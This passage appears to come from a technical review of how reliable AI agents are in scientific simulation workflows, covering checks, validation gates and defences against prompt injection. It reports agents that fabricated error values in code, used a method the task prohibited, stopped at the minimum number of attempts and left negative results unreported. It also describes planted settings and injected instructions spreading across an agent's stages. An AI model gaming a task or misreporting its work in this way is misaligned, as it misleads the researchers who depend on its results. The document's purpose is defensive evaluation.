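**Marking untrusted text** had the least effect. The label identifies the text's source but doesn't determine how the model uses the content, so the model can still treat slanted text as evidence.

**Filtering** works only if the injected text is recognizable as an attack. It can also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. When Zhang and colleagues added a trained detector to their ten models, successful attacks fell from 40% to 29% and completed tasks from 57% to 49%. For GPT-5, successful attacks fell by only four percentage points and completed tasks by fourteen.

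**Restricting permissions** can limit the harm from hostile text even when nobody recognises it. If the agent that reads papers cannot submit jobs or change files, an instruction in a paper cannot make it do either directly. The agent can still pass the instruction to another agent with more permissions, so the harness should let it return only specified fields, such as a value, a unit and the supporting passage. It could still return a false value in the correct field.

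Checking the final action worked best in the chemistry tests, partly because it does not depend on how the attack arrived. But the benchmark favors a registry because every target was a known hazard, and a registry would not list a new substance. The registry also worked much better with some models than with others, reducing GPT-5.1's rate from 36% to 6% but DeepSeek's only from 37% to 23%. Yao and colleagues did not measure how many legitimate requests these checks would block.

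A time step of 3 fs planted in a manual would get past most of these defences, because the agent is allowed to take settings from manuals, the text contains no suspicious instruction, the simulation needs no extra permissions and no substance is hazardous. Comparing the time step with the approved plan helps only if someone approved the plan before the agent read the manual and stored it where the agent cannot edit it. If the plan lets the agent take the value from the literature, the agent needs a test that does not depend on the source, such as the energy-drift test for a time step.

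An operator can safely test whether checks would catch a planted value by putting a wrong setting into a private copy of a manual and giving the agent a small job that uses that setting. If the wrong value reaches the final report without a warning, the checks would probably also miss one planted by an attacker.

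## Which failures recur across stages and how they spread

A wrong time step can enter a study through the plan, a manual, a tool call or a repair. Most other faults can also enter at several stages, so an operator who checks only one stage will miss some. Once a fault is in the study, later stages may build on it.

### Five failures across seven stages

The table shows how strong the evidence is for five common failures at each stage. "Measured" means researchers have counted the failure in simulation work. "Elsewhere" means they have counted it only in other work or in a mix of fields. "Cases" means there are individual examples but no rate, and "argued" means there is only a plausible argument so far.

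| Stage | Invented content | Untrusted text taken as instruction | Plausible but wrong values | Loss of earlier constraints | Completion mistaken for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Argued | Elsewhere | Cases | Cases | Argued |
| Literature | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Argued | Elsewhere |
| Tool calls | Measured | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Cases | Elsewhere |
| Settings | Measured | Argued | Measured | Measured | Measured |
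| Running | Measured | Cases | Measured | Cases | Measured |
| Analysis | Cases | Argued | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Report | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |

Only 11 of the 35 combinations have measurements from simulation work, and all 11 are in the stages from tool calls through analysis. At those stages, a program can check for invalid commands or compare a number with a reference value, while judging a plan or a report usually takes an expert.

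A few years ago, most entries in the table would probably have been marked "argued". For example, *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes weaknesses in five parts of a scientific agent: the language model, planning, action, external tools and memory. These weaknesses include false facts, endless loops and unreliable sources, but the paper does not measure any of them.

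Failure caused by untrusted text is the only kind that nobody has measured in simulation work. Research on agents in general covers some entry points for attack much more than others. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) counted the entry points used in 74 papers. They found that 42 papers attacked through the user's request or the system prompt, 24 through tool replies, 17 through retrieved documents and five through messages between agents. None attacked the step in which an agent reviews its own reasoning. That gap matters for systems such as Paimon, whose critic reads an executor's whole history, including any hostile text in it.

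The other four failures can appear together in a single set of runs. *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) gave 15 agent configurations eight modelling tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy, such as approximating the signal from two merging black holes. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote made-up error values into its code on four tasks. Opus 4.8 got the lowest error on a task that required an explicit formula, but it used a learned model, which the task prohibited. Opus 4.7 checked one of its models on only 20 samples instead of the full validation set.

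The same runs show how an agent can focus on completing a checklist and neglect the result. The instructions required at least 20 modelling approaches per task. In 69 of 87 records the agent tried between 20 and 24, including 32 in which it stopped at exactly 20. Later attempts were typically no better than earlier ones. A search of the agents' change logs for 21 phrases used to admit a negative result found none for nine of the 13 configurations that passed the integrity checks.

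Ranking the stages by failure count would be risky. Islam and colleagues had two models independently write scripts to search the agents' files for signs of failure. One script found 34 problems with evaluation and 10 with physics, while the other found 78 and 1. The scripts defined failures differently, so a low count for a stage may only mean that the script did not search for the right problems.

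### How small failure rates compound

If every stage has to succeed, the probability that the whole study succeeds is the product of the stages' conditional pass rates:

$$P=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n$$

The conditional pass rate $p_k$ is the share of runs that pass stage $k$ among those that reach it. If this rate is 95% at every stage, 77% of runs pass all five stages of a five-stage task, and 36% pass all twenty stages of a twenty-stage task. To complete twenty stages in 90% of runs, an agent needs a pass rate of 99.5% at each stage.

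Each rate in the formula counts only runs that passed the earlier stages, so the stages need not be independent. Independence matters when somebody tests the stages separately and multiplies the results. For example, an agent may analyse a clean test trajectory well but do worse on one from its own simulation.

The product of the stages' success rates also does not show what happens to the failed runs. Suppose that 5% of runs go wrong at each of five stages. If every error is silent and nobody checks, 23% of the delivered results are wrong. If checks catch four out of five errors and the agent repairs those properly, 1% of runs go wrong unnoticed at each stage, and about 5% of the delivered results are wrong.

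### Paimon's five-stage test

Park and colleagues measured compounding on the lithium calculation from the running example. At twelve hours each, 300 full runs would take 3,600 hours on a graphics processor, so they put a validation gate after each of the five stages. An agent that passed a gate continued from a precomputed output instead of running the long simulation.

The first gate checked the relaxed structure, including its composition, largest force and the distance between lithium ions. At the next three gates, a language model checked the simulation script against a list of requirements, and its verdicts matched those of human graders on all 84 scripts that people also checked. The production gate also required the volume of the starting structure to be within 0.001% of the reference. The last gate compared the diffusion coefficient with the reference value.

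Park and colleagues started with a baseline and added three components in turn:

- the file contract, a shared data format for passing results between agents;
- the critic, which reviews an executor's work;
- episodic memory, which supplies the record of an earlier successful run as an example.

They tested each configuration 300 times at low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model works through a problem before it answers. This limit did not apply to the orchestrator. They then tested medium effort in 100 runs with one solvent.

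| Configuration | Passed all five stages | Average pass rate per stage | If twenty stages were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, low effort | 29.7% | 78% | 0.8% |
| All three components, low effort | 74.7% | 94% | 31% |
| All three components, medium effort | 90.0% | 98% | 66% |

The last two columns, calculated from the measured rates, show why 90% on a five-stage study does not guarantee the same rate on a longer one.

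The file contract raised the production stage's conditional pass rate by 29.9 percentage points. The critic raised the final stage's conditional pass rate by 14.8 points and made errors there harder to mistake for correct results. Among runs that reached the final gate, the share that failed with a diffusion coefficient within a factor of two of the correct value fell from 17.8% to 7.5%. Memory raised the overall pass rate by 6.4 points, with gains spread across all five stages.

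For the memory result, Park and colleagues took the example records from runs that had passed the gates, so they knew the examples were sound. But in new research, an agent could store a run with a silent error as a success and copy the error into later studies.

The overall rates may make the agents look somewhat worse than they are, because the numerical gates were very strict. An agent that chose a snapshot with almost the same density as the reference would fail the production gate, although the resulting diffusion coefficient might be usable. But the test was easier than real work in one respect, because every stage began with a correct input, so an error that passed one gate undetected could not affect the next stage.

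### How one agent misread another's log

The file contract helped most at the production stage because it removed errors in passing one step's output to the next. Before production, the Freud agent, which handles the analysis, has to find the snapshot whose density is closest to the average. In the baseline, it made a wrong assumption about the contents of the log from the LAMMPS agent's simulation and picked the wrong snapshot. The production simulation could still start from that snapshot, so the error was silent.

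An invented example shows how this can happen. The equilibration stage runs for 0.4 ns in steps of 1 fs and saves a snapshot every 10 steps, which gives 40,000 snapshots. The log records the density only every 100 steps, which gives 4,000 lines. If line 3,000 has the best density, that density occurred 0.3 ns into the run. An agent that assumes one line per snapshot will take snapshot 3,000, from 0.03 ns, when the liquid is still settling.

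Under the file contract, the agent that produces the data also saves what the next agent needs to interpret them. It writes tables to an HDF5 file, a common format for scientific data, together with a description and links to related files. In the description, it might record whether the coordinates of an atom that leaves the simulation box continue outside it or wrap to the opposite side. The next agent inspects the file and writes any conversion code it needs.

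When agents used the file contract, no handoff errors occurred at the production stage, at either low or medium effort. The baseline agent's instructions already included the LAMMPS units and advice on reading the output, so a description attached to the data was apparently a better guide than general advice. But a language model writes that description, and the next agent has little reason to doubt a false one. Adding code that counts the snapshots and compares their times with the log would help.

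Density functional theory calculations have similar handoffs. A common workflow first calculates a material's electron density, then uses the saved density to find how many electron states exist at each energy. In *LatticeMind*, Vegh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini to write all the VASP input files for 19 cases in one go. Seven cases ran to completion. Thirteen cases required passing a saved density from one calculation to the next, and the model set up none of these transfers correctly.

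Vegh and colleagues' LatticeMind makes these links explicit before it writes any input. The agent first lists the required calculations, the files each must create or read, and the checks each must pass. Ordinary code then confirms, among other things, that the second calculation reads the density saved by the first. LatticeMind's contract can also catch a missing step, because it specifies in advance which data must exist, whereas Paimon's describes data that already exist.

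### Thirty complete runs

A test with precomputed outputs cannot show how an agent reacts to the random variation in a real simulation. So Park and colleagues ran Paimon from start to finish 30 times at medium effort, with the file contract and critic but without memory. They then did the same with a single GPT-5 agent that had all the expert knowledge, tools and executor instructions in one context.

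| Outcome | Paimon | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 22 | 17 passed |
| Benign error | 4 | Not listed separately |
| Loud error | 0 | 1 |
| Silent error | 4 | 12 |

The fairest comparison is probably 26 usable results against the single agent's 17, because those 17 passes may include benign errors, such as skipping the tritium mass.

Four of Paimon's eight errors were the unconverged values described earlier, three of them benign and one silent. The other four, three of them silent, were kinds of error that the gates in the five-stage test check for. Some of these checks, such as whether the script restores the hydrogen mass, work just as well when nobody knows the answer.

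Four silent errors in 30 runs is a rate of 13%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 5% to 30%. None of the runs ended in a loud error, so a user who watched only for crashes and absurd values would have accepted all four wrong results.

The single agent made the same kinds of silent and loud errors as Paimon's agents, such as choosing the wrong snapshot. Its one loud error came from a wrong unit conversion. It used 55% as many GPT-5 output tokens as Paimon's agents, but its errors took longer to classify because somebody had to read one long transcript.

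Park and colleagues warn that the single agent was not the best possible one and that the result does not show multi-agent systems to be more reliable in general. Paimon also had a critic, while the description of the single agent does not mention one. The difference between 4 and 12 silent errors is probably not due to chance, but it could come from the critic's review as much as from the division of work.

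### Do injected instructions gain or lose effect?

An error can grow, shrink or stay the same as later stages process it. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) measured this at NVIDIA for attacks on the company's AI-Q Research Assistant. The assistant follows a fixed sequence in which it summarises sources from documents and the web, revises the summary with further searches, and produces a final report.

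The researchers inserted hostile text at one point and measured its effect after each of the three steps. Measuring every step shows where an attack fails, which testing only the final report cannot do. They wrote 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for 2,310 runs and 6,930 measurements. The attack was in the user's request in eight scenarios and in the search results in the other 14. They scored each measurement from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full success).

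| Source of the attack | After the first summary | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks through search results lost more than half their effect as they spread across stages. Ghosh and colleagues report reductions of 68% and 65% for the last two steps, but these would leave a score of only 0.04. The numbers fit if the two steps instead reduced the score to about 68% and then 65% of its previous value, which would put the middle score near 0.26.

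The slight rise for attacks in the user's request is less certain. A language model did much of the scoring, and it matched a person's score exactly on only 77% of 99 sampled reports. The two kinds of attack also had different aims, so the table does not isolate the effect of where the attack entered. Users asked for things such as drug-production information, and that request remained the task at every later step. Many of the attacks in search results were meant to add unrelated content to the report, such as a phishing link, which revision would tend to remove.

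A false simulation setting fits the subject of its report, so revision would be less likely to remove it. The scenario closest to this in the NVIDIA test tried to make the agent report false financial figures. That category of attack scored comparatively low, but this scenario succeeded fully at least once in its 105 runs.

A wrong number can also pass through several stages unchanged, as the inlet velocity did in the graphene study. Some errors stay hidden until a calculation depends on them. In the same study, Chiang and He describe an omission that had no visible effect in the first three stages, because the growth surface played no active part in them. It became apparent only when a later stage produced the wrong flow pattern.

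As a defence in the NVIDIA test, Ghosh and colleagues told the model that writes the final report not to include unrelated links or phrases. This roughly halved the scores in the scenarios they retested, but at least one attack still succeeded in each. In a separate test with 2,200 harmful requests, rules at the earlier steps and a small guard model at the last step reduced the attack success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%.

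### Would a stronger model make the structure unnecessary?

Better models and more reasoning effort both help. Increasing reasoning effort raised Paimon's pass rate from 74.7% to 90.0%, and GPT-5.4 nearly doubled the share of correct copper deposition scripts. If a future model passed 99.9% of stages on its own, it would complete a twenty-stage study about 98% of the time, and most of the extra components would add little.

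Park and colleagues argue that structure will remain necessary because the pass rate falls from stage to stage. This is weak evidence, since the overall pass rate of any agent that sometimes fails will fall as the workflow gets longer. Their handoff result is better evidence, because handoff errors still occurred at medium reasoning effort and disappeared only when the agents exchanged a description of the data. More reasoning does not supply information that an agent never received, although a stronger model might look for it.

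The LatticeMind tests separate the parts of the structure more cleanly because Vegh and colleagues kept the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and added one component at a time. They ran each version three times on each of 23 cases.

| Version | Runs with the correct result |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0% |
| With documentation | 1.4% |
| With a list of required calculations, files and links | 58.0% |
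| With automatic checks of the input | 79.7% |
| With repair of the faults that those checks find | 100% |

Another version, which repaired its input only after a calculation had failed, reached 71.0%. It attempted 14 repairs, and five succeeded. It used about twice as many tokens per correct result as the full system because it found missing steps too late.

In a larger test, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each solved all 44 cases with the full system. Of these 132 runs, 119 passed the checks on the first attempt and 13 needed one repair.

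The perfect score warrants some caution because Vegh and colleagues adapted the test cases from tutorials and built the checks partly from tutorials too, so the checks may suit these cases unusually well. The jump from 58.0% to 79.7% is also puzzling, because they say the checks at that point only rejected faulty projects, and rejection alone cannot produce more correct ones. The software also converts known alternative names of input fields to the right ones, which may explain part of the gain. Above all, they tested no flagship model, so their claim that such models would narrow the gap but not close it is a prediction.

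A newer model can also do worse on a particular task. In the gravitational-wave tests, Opus 4.8 had the lowest error on the waveform task but a mismatch of 0.71 on another task, where its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had reached 0.000005. These were single attempts, so they may be a poor guide to the models' average ability, but they are still a reason to test a new model on the actual workflow before removing any checks.

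The evidence is much stronger for explicit links and automatic checks than for dividing the work among several agents. A single agent can use both links and checks, and Park and colleagues note that single-agent systems are becoming more common because they avoid the overhead of coordination. An operator can find out which checks a new model still needs by repeating the LatticeMind experiment on a few studies with known answers, removing one check at a time. Each version needs several runs, because a fault that occurs in one run out of eight will often not appear in the first three.

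## Deciding whether to accept the result

Accepting a result means deciding that it is good enough for a particular use. A diffusion coefficient that is 30% too high may be accurate enough to rule out a very poor electrolyte but not to rank two good ones. The plan should therefore state the acceptance conditions before anyone sees the result.

In the EasyFoam tests, Yin and colleagues recorded each condition as pass, fail or unknown. A condition is unknown if the evidence for it is missing, and an unknown blocks acceptance just as a failure does. Without this third category, a check that could not run may look like a pass.

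### Six checks, from cheap to costly

It makes sense to start with the quickest checks and stop at the first failure. The times below are rough estimates for the running example, a diffusion coefficient from a twelve-hour calculation.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance: trace each number to its tool call and file | Fabricated or outdated values, unreported runs | An accurate record of the wrong simulation | Seconds |
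| Input against request | Wrong temperature or time step, unapproved repairs, planted settings | Mistakes in the plan, settings the plan leaves open | Minutes |
| Fixed physical checks | Broken molecules, drifting density, lost mass or energy | A consistent simulation of the wrong problem | Minutes |
| Convergence | A time step, box or run length that affects the answer | An unsuitable force field, a wrong material | Up to several full simulations |
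| Independent rerun | Chance results, slips in one script, faulty analysis code | Mistakes that both attempts share | A new set-up and a full simulation |
| Expert reading | An unsuitable model, a wrong question, an implausible trend | Small numerical errors, anything the expert isn't shown | Hours of a specialist's time |

The first check should include the citations behind any setting taken from the literature.

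*Reliability by Architecture* shows why it is necessary both to compare the input with the request and to check the physics. It describes an agent that uses the program GEOS to simulate underground storage of carbon dioxide. One request specified injection at 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The agent's input files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and never stopped the injection. The stored mass still rose by the amount injected, so the mass-balance check passed.

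In another test, the developers put seven faults into a valid input, one at a time, and switched off the checks that normally precede a run. Five faults caused a crash or failed the physical checks, and the other two passed. One was a negative density for the solid rock, which went unnoticed because the check covered only the fluid's density. The other gave the sealing layer the permeability of the storage zone, so that it no longer worked as a seal. That value is normal for rock, so the error can be found only by comparing the input with the request.

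Physical checks can also miss poor numerical settings. The developers raised the initial time step of one simulation from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds and disabled a feature that steadies the solver. The run finished and passed every physical check, but its results differed from the original run's by up to 8.6%. A convergence test likewise compares a run with a stricter version of it.

How much a rerun proves depends on what changes. Repeating the same input with new starting velocities measures only chance variation. A fresh agent that starts from the original request also redoes the planning and writes a new script, but it may make the same mistake. In Paimon's lithium test, 99 of 100 baseline scripts wrongly subtracted the ions' average movement, so any two would almost always have agreed on a value that was too low. Recomputing the displacement from the saved trajectory with a different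 program would expose this error without a new simulation.

Rerunning a simulation once is also a weak check on a noisy result. If single runs have a standard deviation of 20%, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 20\% \approx 28\%$, so two valid results can easily differ by 40%.

Expert review comes last because specialists have little time, but the expert should already have approved the force field and the other main choices in the plan. It also helps if the expert can run the simulations, as the graders of Paimon's scripts did.

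When an agent repairs a fault after a failed check, it needs to regenerate and recheck the results that depend on the repaired part. EasyFoam does this automatically by looking for the earliest faulty stage, repairing it and discarding everything downstream. On 63 tasks, the full system produced 35 acceptable results, compared with 32 when it retried the whole case and 31 without any repair. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the rule is still sensible because an old result can otherwise make a repaired simulation look valid.

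### Validation before the run

Some checks need only the input files, so they can serve as validation gates before the simulation starts. LatticeMind's gate checks the links between calculations. It also checks that every input field exists and has the right type of value, that the pseudopotential files are in place, and that the atomic structure meets simple geometric limits. If a check fails, LatticeMind returns the error to the component that wrote the file, so that it can repair it. LatticeMind allows a limited number of repairs, up to three in the benchmark, and stops if the checks still fail.

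An agent that repairs its input only after a run fails can lose hours waiting for a twelve-hour simulation to fail, and a calculation that reads the wrong file may not fail at all.

Vegh and colleagues tested what each part of LatticeMind contributes by removing one at a time, with 69 runs for each version.

| Part removed | Correct runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| List of required calculations, files and links | 87% |
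| Documentation | 84% |
| Repair before the run | 80% |
| Validation gate, and the repair that depends on it | 58% |

Removing the list caused a drop of only 13 percentage points, although adding it to a model with documentation had brought a gain of 57. The drop was smaller because the gate catches many of the mistakes that the list prevents. So an operator who removes a safeguard and sees little change can't conclude that it is useless, because another safeguard may catch the same mistakes.

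Passing this kind of gate shows that the files are consistent, but not that the physics is right. Vegh and colleagues leave the questions of convergence and whether the model is suitable to further calculations and expert review.

### Dividing the work between the model and fixed code

*Reliability by Architecture* lists four ways in which model-written input goes wrong:

- The model writes something the simulator cannot accept.
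- It combines parts that are each valid but don't fit together or don't match the request.
- A repair damages parts of the input that already worked.
- An error remains even though the simulation finishes.

A case from the agent's development illustrates the third. The model rewrote a whole input file to remove some warnings and also deleted the event that drove the solver. The simulator then exited without computing any time steps.

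The developers responded by giving the model and fixed code different jobs.

| Stage | Language model | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Extracts the requested quantities | Fills gaps with recorded defaults, or stops if it recognises an ambiguity that no rule covers |
| Input | Chooses how to build the geometry and writes parts that no rule covers | Converts units, calculates starting pressures, links the parts |
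| Repair | Interprets the log and proposes an edit | Rejects edits that break the format or remove required content, and limits retries |
| Acceptance | May summarise the result | Applies the required checks and withholds acceptance if any does not pass |

They tested this division on two flow problems, with ten attempts per problem for each configuration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the input in all 80 attempts. Each row adds one component to the configuration in the row above.

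| Configuration | Valid format | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation, examples and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that corrects the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that calculates the starting state and well pressures | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation alone, the model wrote valid files, but none described the requested physical state. The starting pressure depends on the fluid's density, and the model's values were wrong until code calculated them. The structural corrections mattered once the calculated values were in place, although they appear useless in the table. In a separate test on 20 saved files, the number accepted fell from 20 to 9 without the corrections.

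The perfect score should be treated with some caution because the developers wrote the rules with these same two problems in mind. It shows that code reliably does what it is programmed to do. A new kind of problem needs new rules, and the results do not show that the agent could manage without them. The repair test has a similar weakness. The agent repaired each of the three planted faults with a single edit, but the developers had chosen faults that suited its existing repair methods.

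Code is generally the better choice when a formula, a table or a direct comparison gives the answer, as in converting units, counting atoms, checking limits and comparing settings with the plan. The model is more useful where nobody can list the cases in advance, as in interpreting a request or an unfamiliar error message.

#### A model that only proposes parameters

*Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz et al., 2026) gives the language model even less freedom. The task was to adjust ten parameters of a disease simulation until it reproduced the observed rates of anal cancer. Each parameter is the yearly probability that a precancerous lesion regresses in one age group. The model proposes ten values and a reason for them. The harness runs the simulation, records the result and returns the error for each age group, and then the model proposes new values.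 Because the model cannot run or change the simulation, a bad guess wastes one run but cannot be recorded as a computed result.

This design also needed few simulations. After 16, its median error was about 27 times lower than that of Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method, after 110. When the probabilities were not allowed to rise with age, the two methods did about equally well. The language model took four to seven times as long overall, because each simulation was fast and running fewer saved little time. The comparison covers one disease model, with ten runs per method and setting.

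In the unconstrained results, the simulated cancer rates fitted the data closely, but the calibrated probabilities jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups, which makes little medical sense. An agent could similarly adjust a force field until it gives the right density and end up with absurd charges on the atoms. Restricting what the model can do prevents fabricated results, but a person still has to say which parameter values are plausible.

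#### Permissions by role

Fixed code can also decide which tools each agent sees. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system in which the harness filters the list by the agent's role. For example, the agent that searches the literature has no access to compute-intensive docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. An agent cannot ignore this filter as it could an instruction in the prompt. A debugging mode makes all tools available, so an operator should confirm that it is off before real work begins.

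Mozi also pauses at certain points so that a scientist can approve a result, correct a parameter or return to an earlier state. In a study of Parkinson's disease, the expert replaced the automatic choice of binding site with one based on a known molecule.

Cao and colleagues claim that Mozi's safeguards "completely mitigate error accumulation", but three case studies cannot establish this. Their benchmark compares whole systems, so it does not show how much the permissions contribute. Permissions can keep an agent from using the wrong tool but do not stop it from entering wrong values, and the team reports that agents based on open models still invented parameters and repeated failed calls.

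### What a second model adds

A model can check things that nobody has written a rule for, such as whether a long input file matches an unusual request. This helped a lot in some tests. For example, Paimon's critic raised the share of correct thermal conductivity scripts from 72% to 95%.

The GEOS developers also tested a model as a reviewer, on twelve valid inputs and twelve copies that each contradicted one requirement. The existing fixed checks covered none of these contradictions. The reviewer found all twelve and proposed corrections. Seven of the corrections passed the fixed checks, but one of those seven also changed an unrelated setting. The reviewer approved only one of the valid inputs and sent the other eleven to a person. The developers had required it to approve at least eleven, so they left it out of their main tests.

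Such a reviewer's objections would barely help a person find the wrong studies. Suppose that 13 of 100 studies are wrong. At the rates in this test, the reviewer would object to all 13 and to about 80 of the 87 correct ones. A person would then have to read 93 studies, of which 14% are wrong, barely more than the original 13%. More specific rules may help. The main judge in DREAMS, for example, rarely objected to valid tool calls, at least in the cases used to refine its rules.

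A reviewer may overlook the same mistakes as the agent. In *CompMat-Bench*, different models sometimes wrote the same wrong input, but this is only indirect evidence, since they were writing rather than reviewing. The GEOS test is also inconclusive. Its reviewer was the same model that wrote the inputs in the main tests, but the developers had inserted the contradictions on purpose, and planted mistakes are easier to find than ones that follow from the reviewer's own misunderstanding.

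Some precautions are easy to take. The reviewer can come from a different company and receive the request and input files without the agent's explanation, which might bias the review. It should cite the exact line and the requirement it violates, so that code or a person can check the objection. It should be able to delay acceptance of a result, but its approval should never replace a fixed check or a convergence test.

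### The price of strict gates

Strict checks use computing time and money. In DREAMS, they raised token use about thirteenfold. Strict checks also reject some valid work, and when every check has to pass, this risk grows with the number of checks. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly rejects 1% of valid results, a valid study has an 18% chance of failing at least one.

Yin and colleagues describe a false alarm of this kind. A shallow-water simulation had reached its required end time, but the checking program could not recognise the lines that showed the time because the solver had indented them. One version of the EasyFoam agent reran the entire simulation and failed the same check. The full version reformatted the solver's output, and the check then passed. This was the right repair, but an agent that is allowed to change the evidence or the checking program could also get a bad result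 accepted, so a person should approve such changes.

Loosening a check's limits reduces false alarms but lets larger errors pass. One GEOS check accepts any permeability within a factor of twelve of the requested value, so it catches a wrong unit but would accept a value ten times too high. Limits should be based on the accuracy the user needs and the numerical error found in convergence tests. The GEOS agent uses the same limits for physical checks on every mesh, and its developers list changing this as future work.

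Research also raises questions for which no rule exists. Vegh and colleagues used LatticeMind to prepare a study of a rhodium cluster on a semiconductor made from indium, gallium and nitrogen. The protocol measured several effects relative to the band gap, but at the highest indium content, two of the three structures had no clear gap. For these, the protocol left the gap undefined and reported a different quantity that can be calculated without one. A check that required a gap would have rejected both structures or encouraged the agent to adjust the threshold until a gap appeared.

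A check can be inapplicable, which is different from its result being unknown. But a study of something new could pass because none of the checks applies to it. The GEOS agent avoids this by requiring at least one applicable physical check. If there is none, the result should go to an expert. The expert may also overrule a failed check, provided the record keeps both the failure and the reason for accepting the result.

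### What repeated runs can prove

How far to trust an agent also depends on how often it goes wrong, and a small number of test runs gives only a rough idea of that. If $x$ of $n$ runs fail and $\hat p=x/n$, the 95% Wilson interval for the true failure rate is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

This formula works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors", which gives an interval of zero width when no run fails. The first two rows below are the complete runs by Paimon and the single agent, and the others are hypothetical.

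| Silent errors | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 30 (Paimon) | 13% | 5–30% |
| 12 in 30 (single agent) | 40% | 25–58% |
| 0 in 1 | 0% | 0–79% |
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 0 in 30 | 0% | 0–11% |
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 0–4% |

When none of $n$ runs fails, the upper limit is approximately $3/n$, which gives 10% for 30 runs. The intervals for Paimon and the single agent overlap slightly, but this does not mean the two are equally reliable, because a similar interval for the difference between them excludes zero, running from about 4 to 46 percentage points.

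The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do later. Thirty runs of one request are weak evidence about a different request. In LatticeMind's main benchmark, each model attempted each of 44 requests once. The 44 successes give an interval of 92–100% for similar requests, but don't show how often a single request would fail if repeated. The GEOS agent's 20 successes give an interval of 84–100%, which applies only to the two problems its developers had worked on.

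A single successful demonstration proves that the agent can do the task, but little else. The GEOS developers presented one such run, on a much harder problem with three geological faults. The agent went from the written request to a checked result in eleven minutes without help. With only one run, a failure rate of 79% would still lie within the confidence interval. None of the faults slipped or opened during the run, so it did not test the agent's set-up for those cases.

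A demonstration means even less if somebody chose it from several attempts. An agent that fails 40% of the time has a 99% chance ($1-0.4^5$) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Viewers should therefore ask how many attempts there were and who checked the result, since a silent error would also look like a success.

To bring the upper limit down to 5%, an agent needs 73 runs in a row without a silent error. In the running example, those runs would take 876 hours on a graphics processor, and the test would have to be repeated for each new model. Most users will have to check each result instead. If Paimon's true rate of silent errors is 13% and the checks catch four out of five of these errors without rejecting valid work, about 3% of the accepted results will be wrong. Across the Wilson interval, that share ranges from 1% to 8%.
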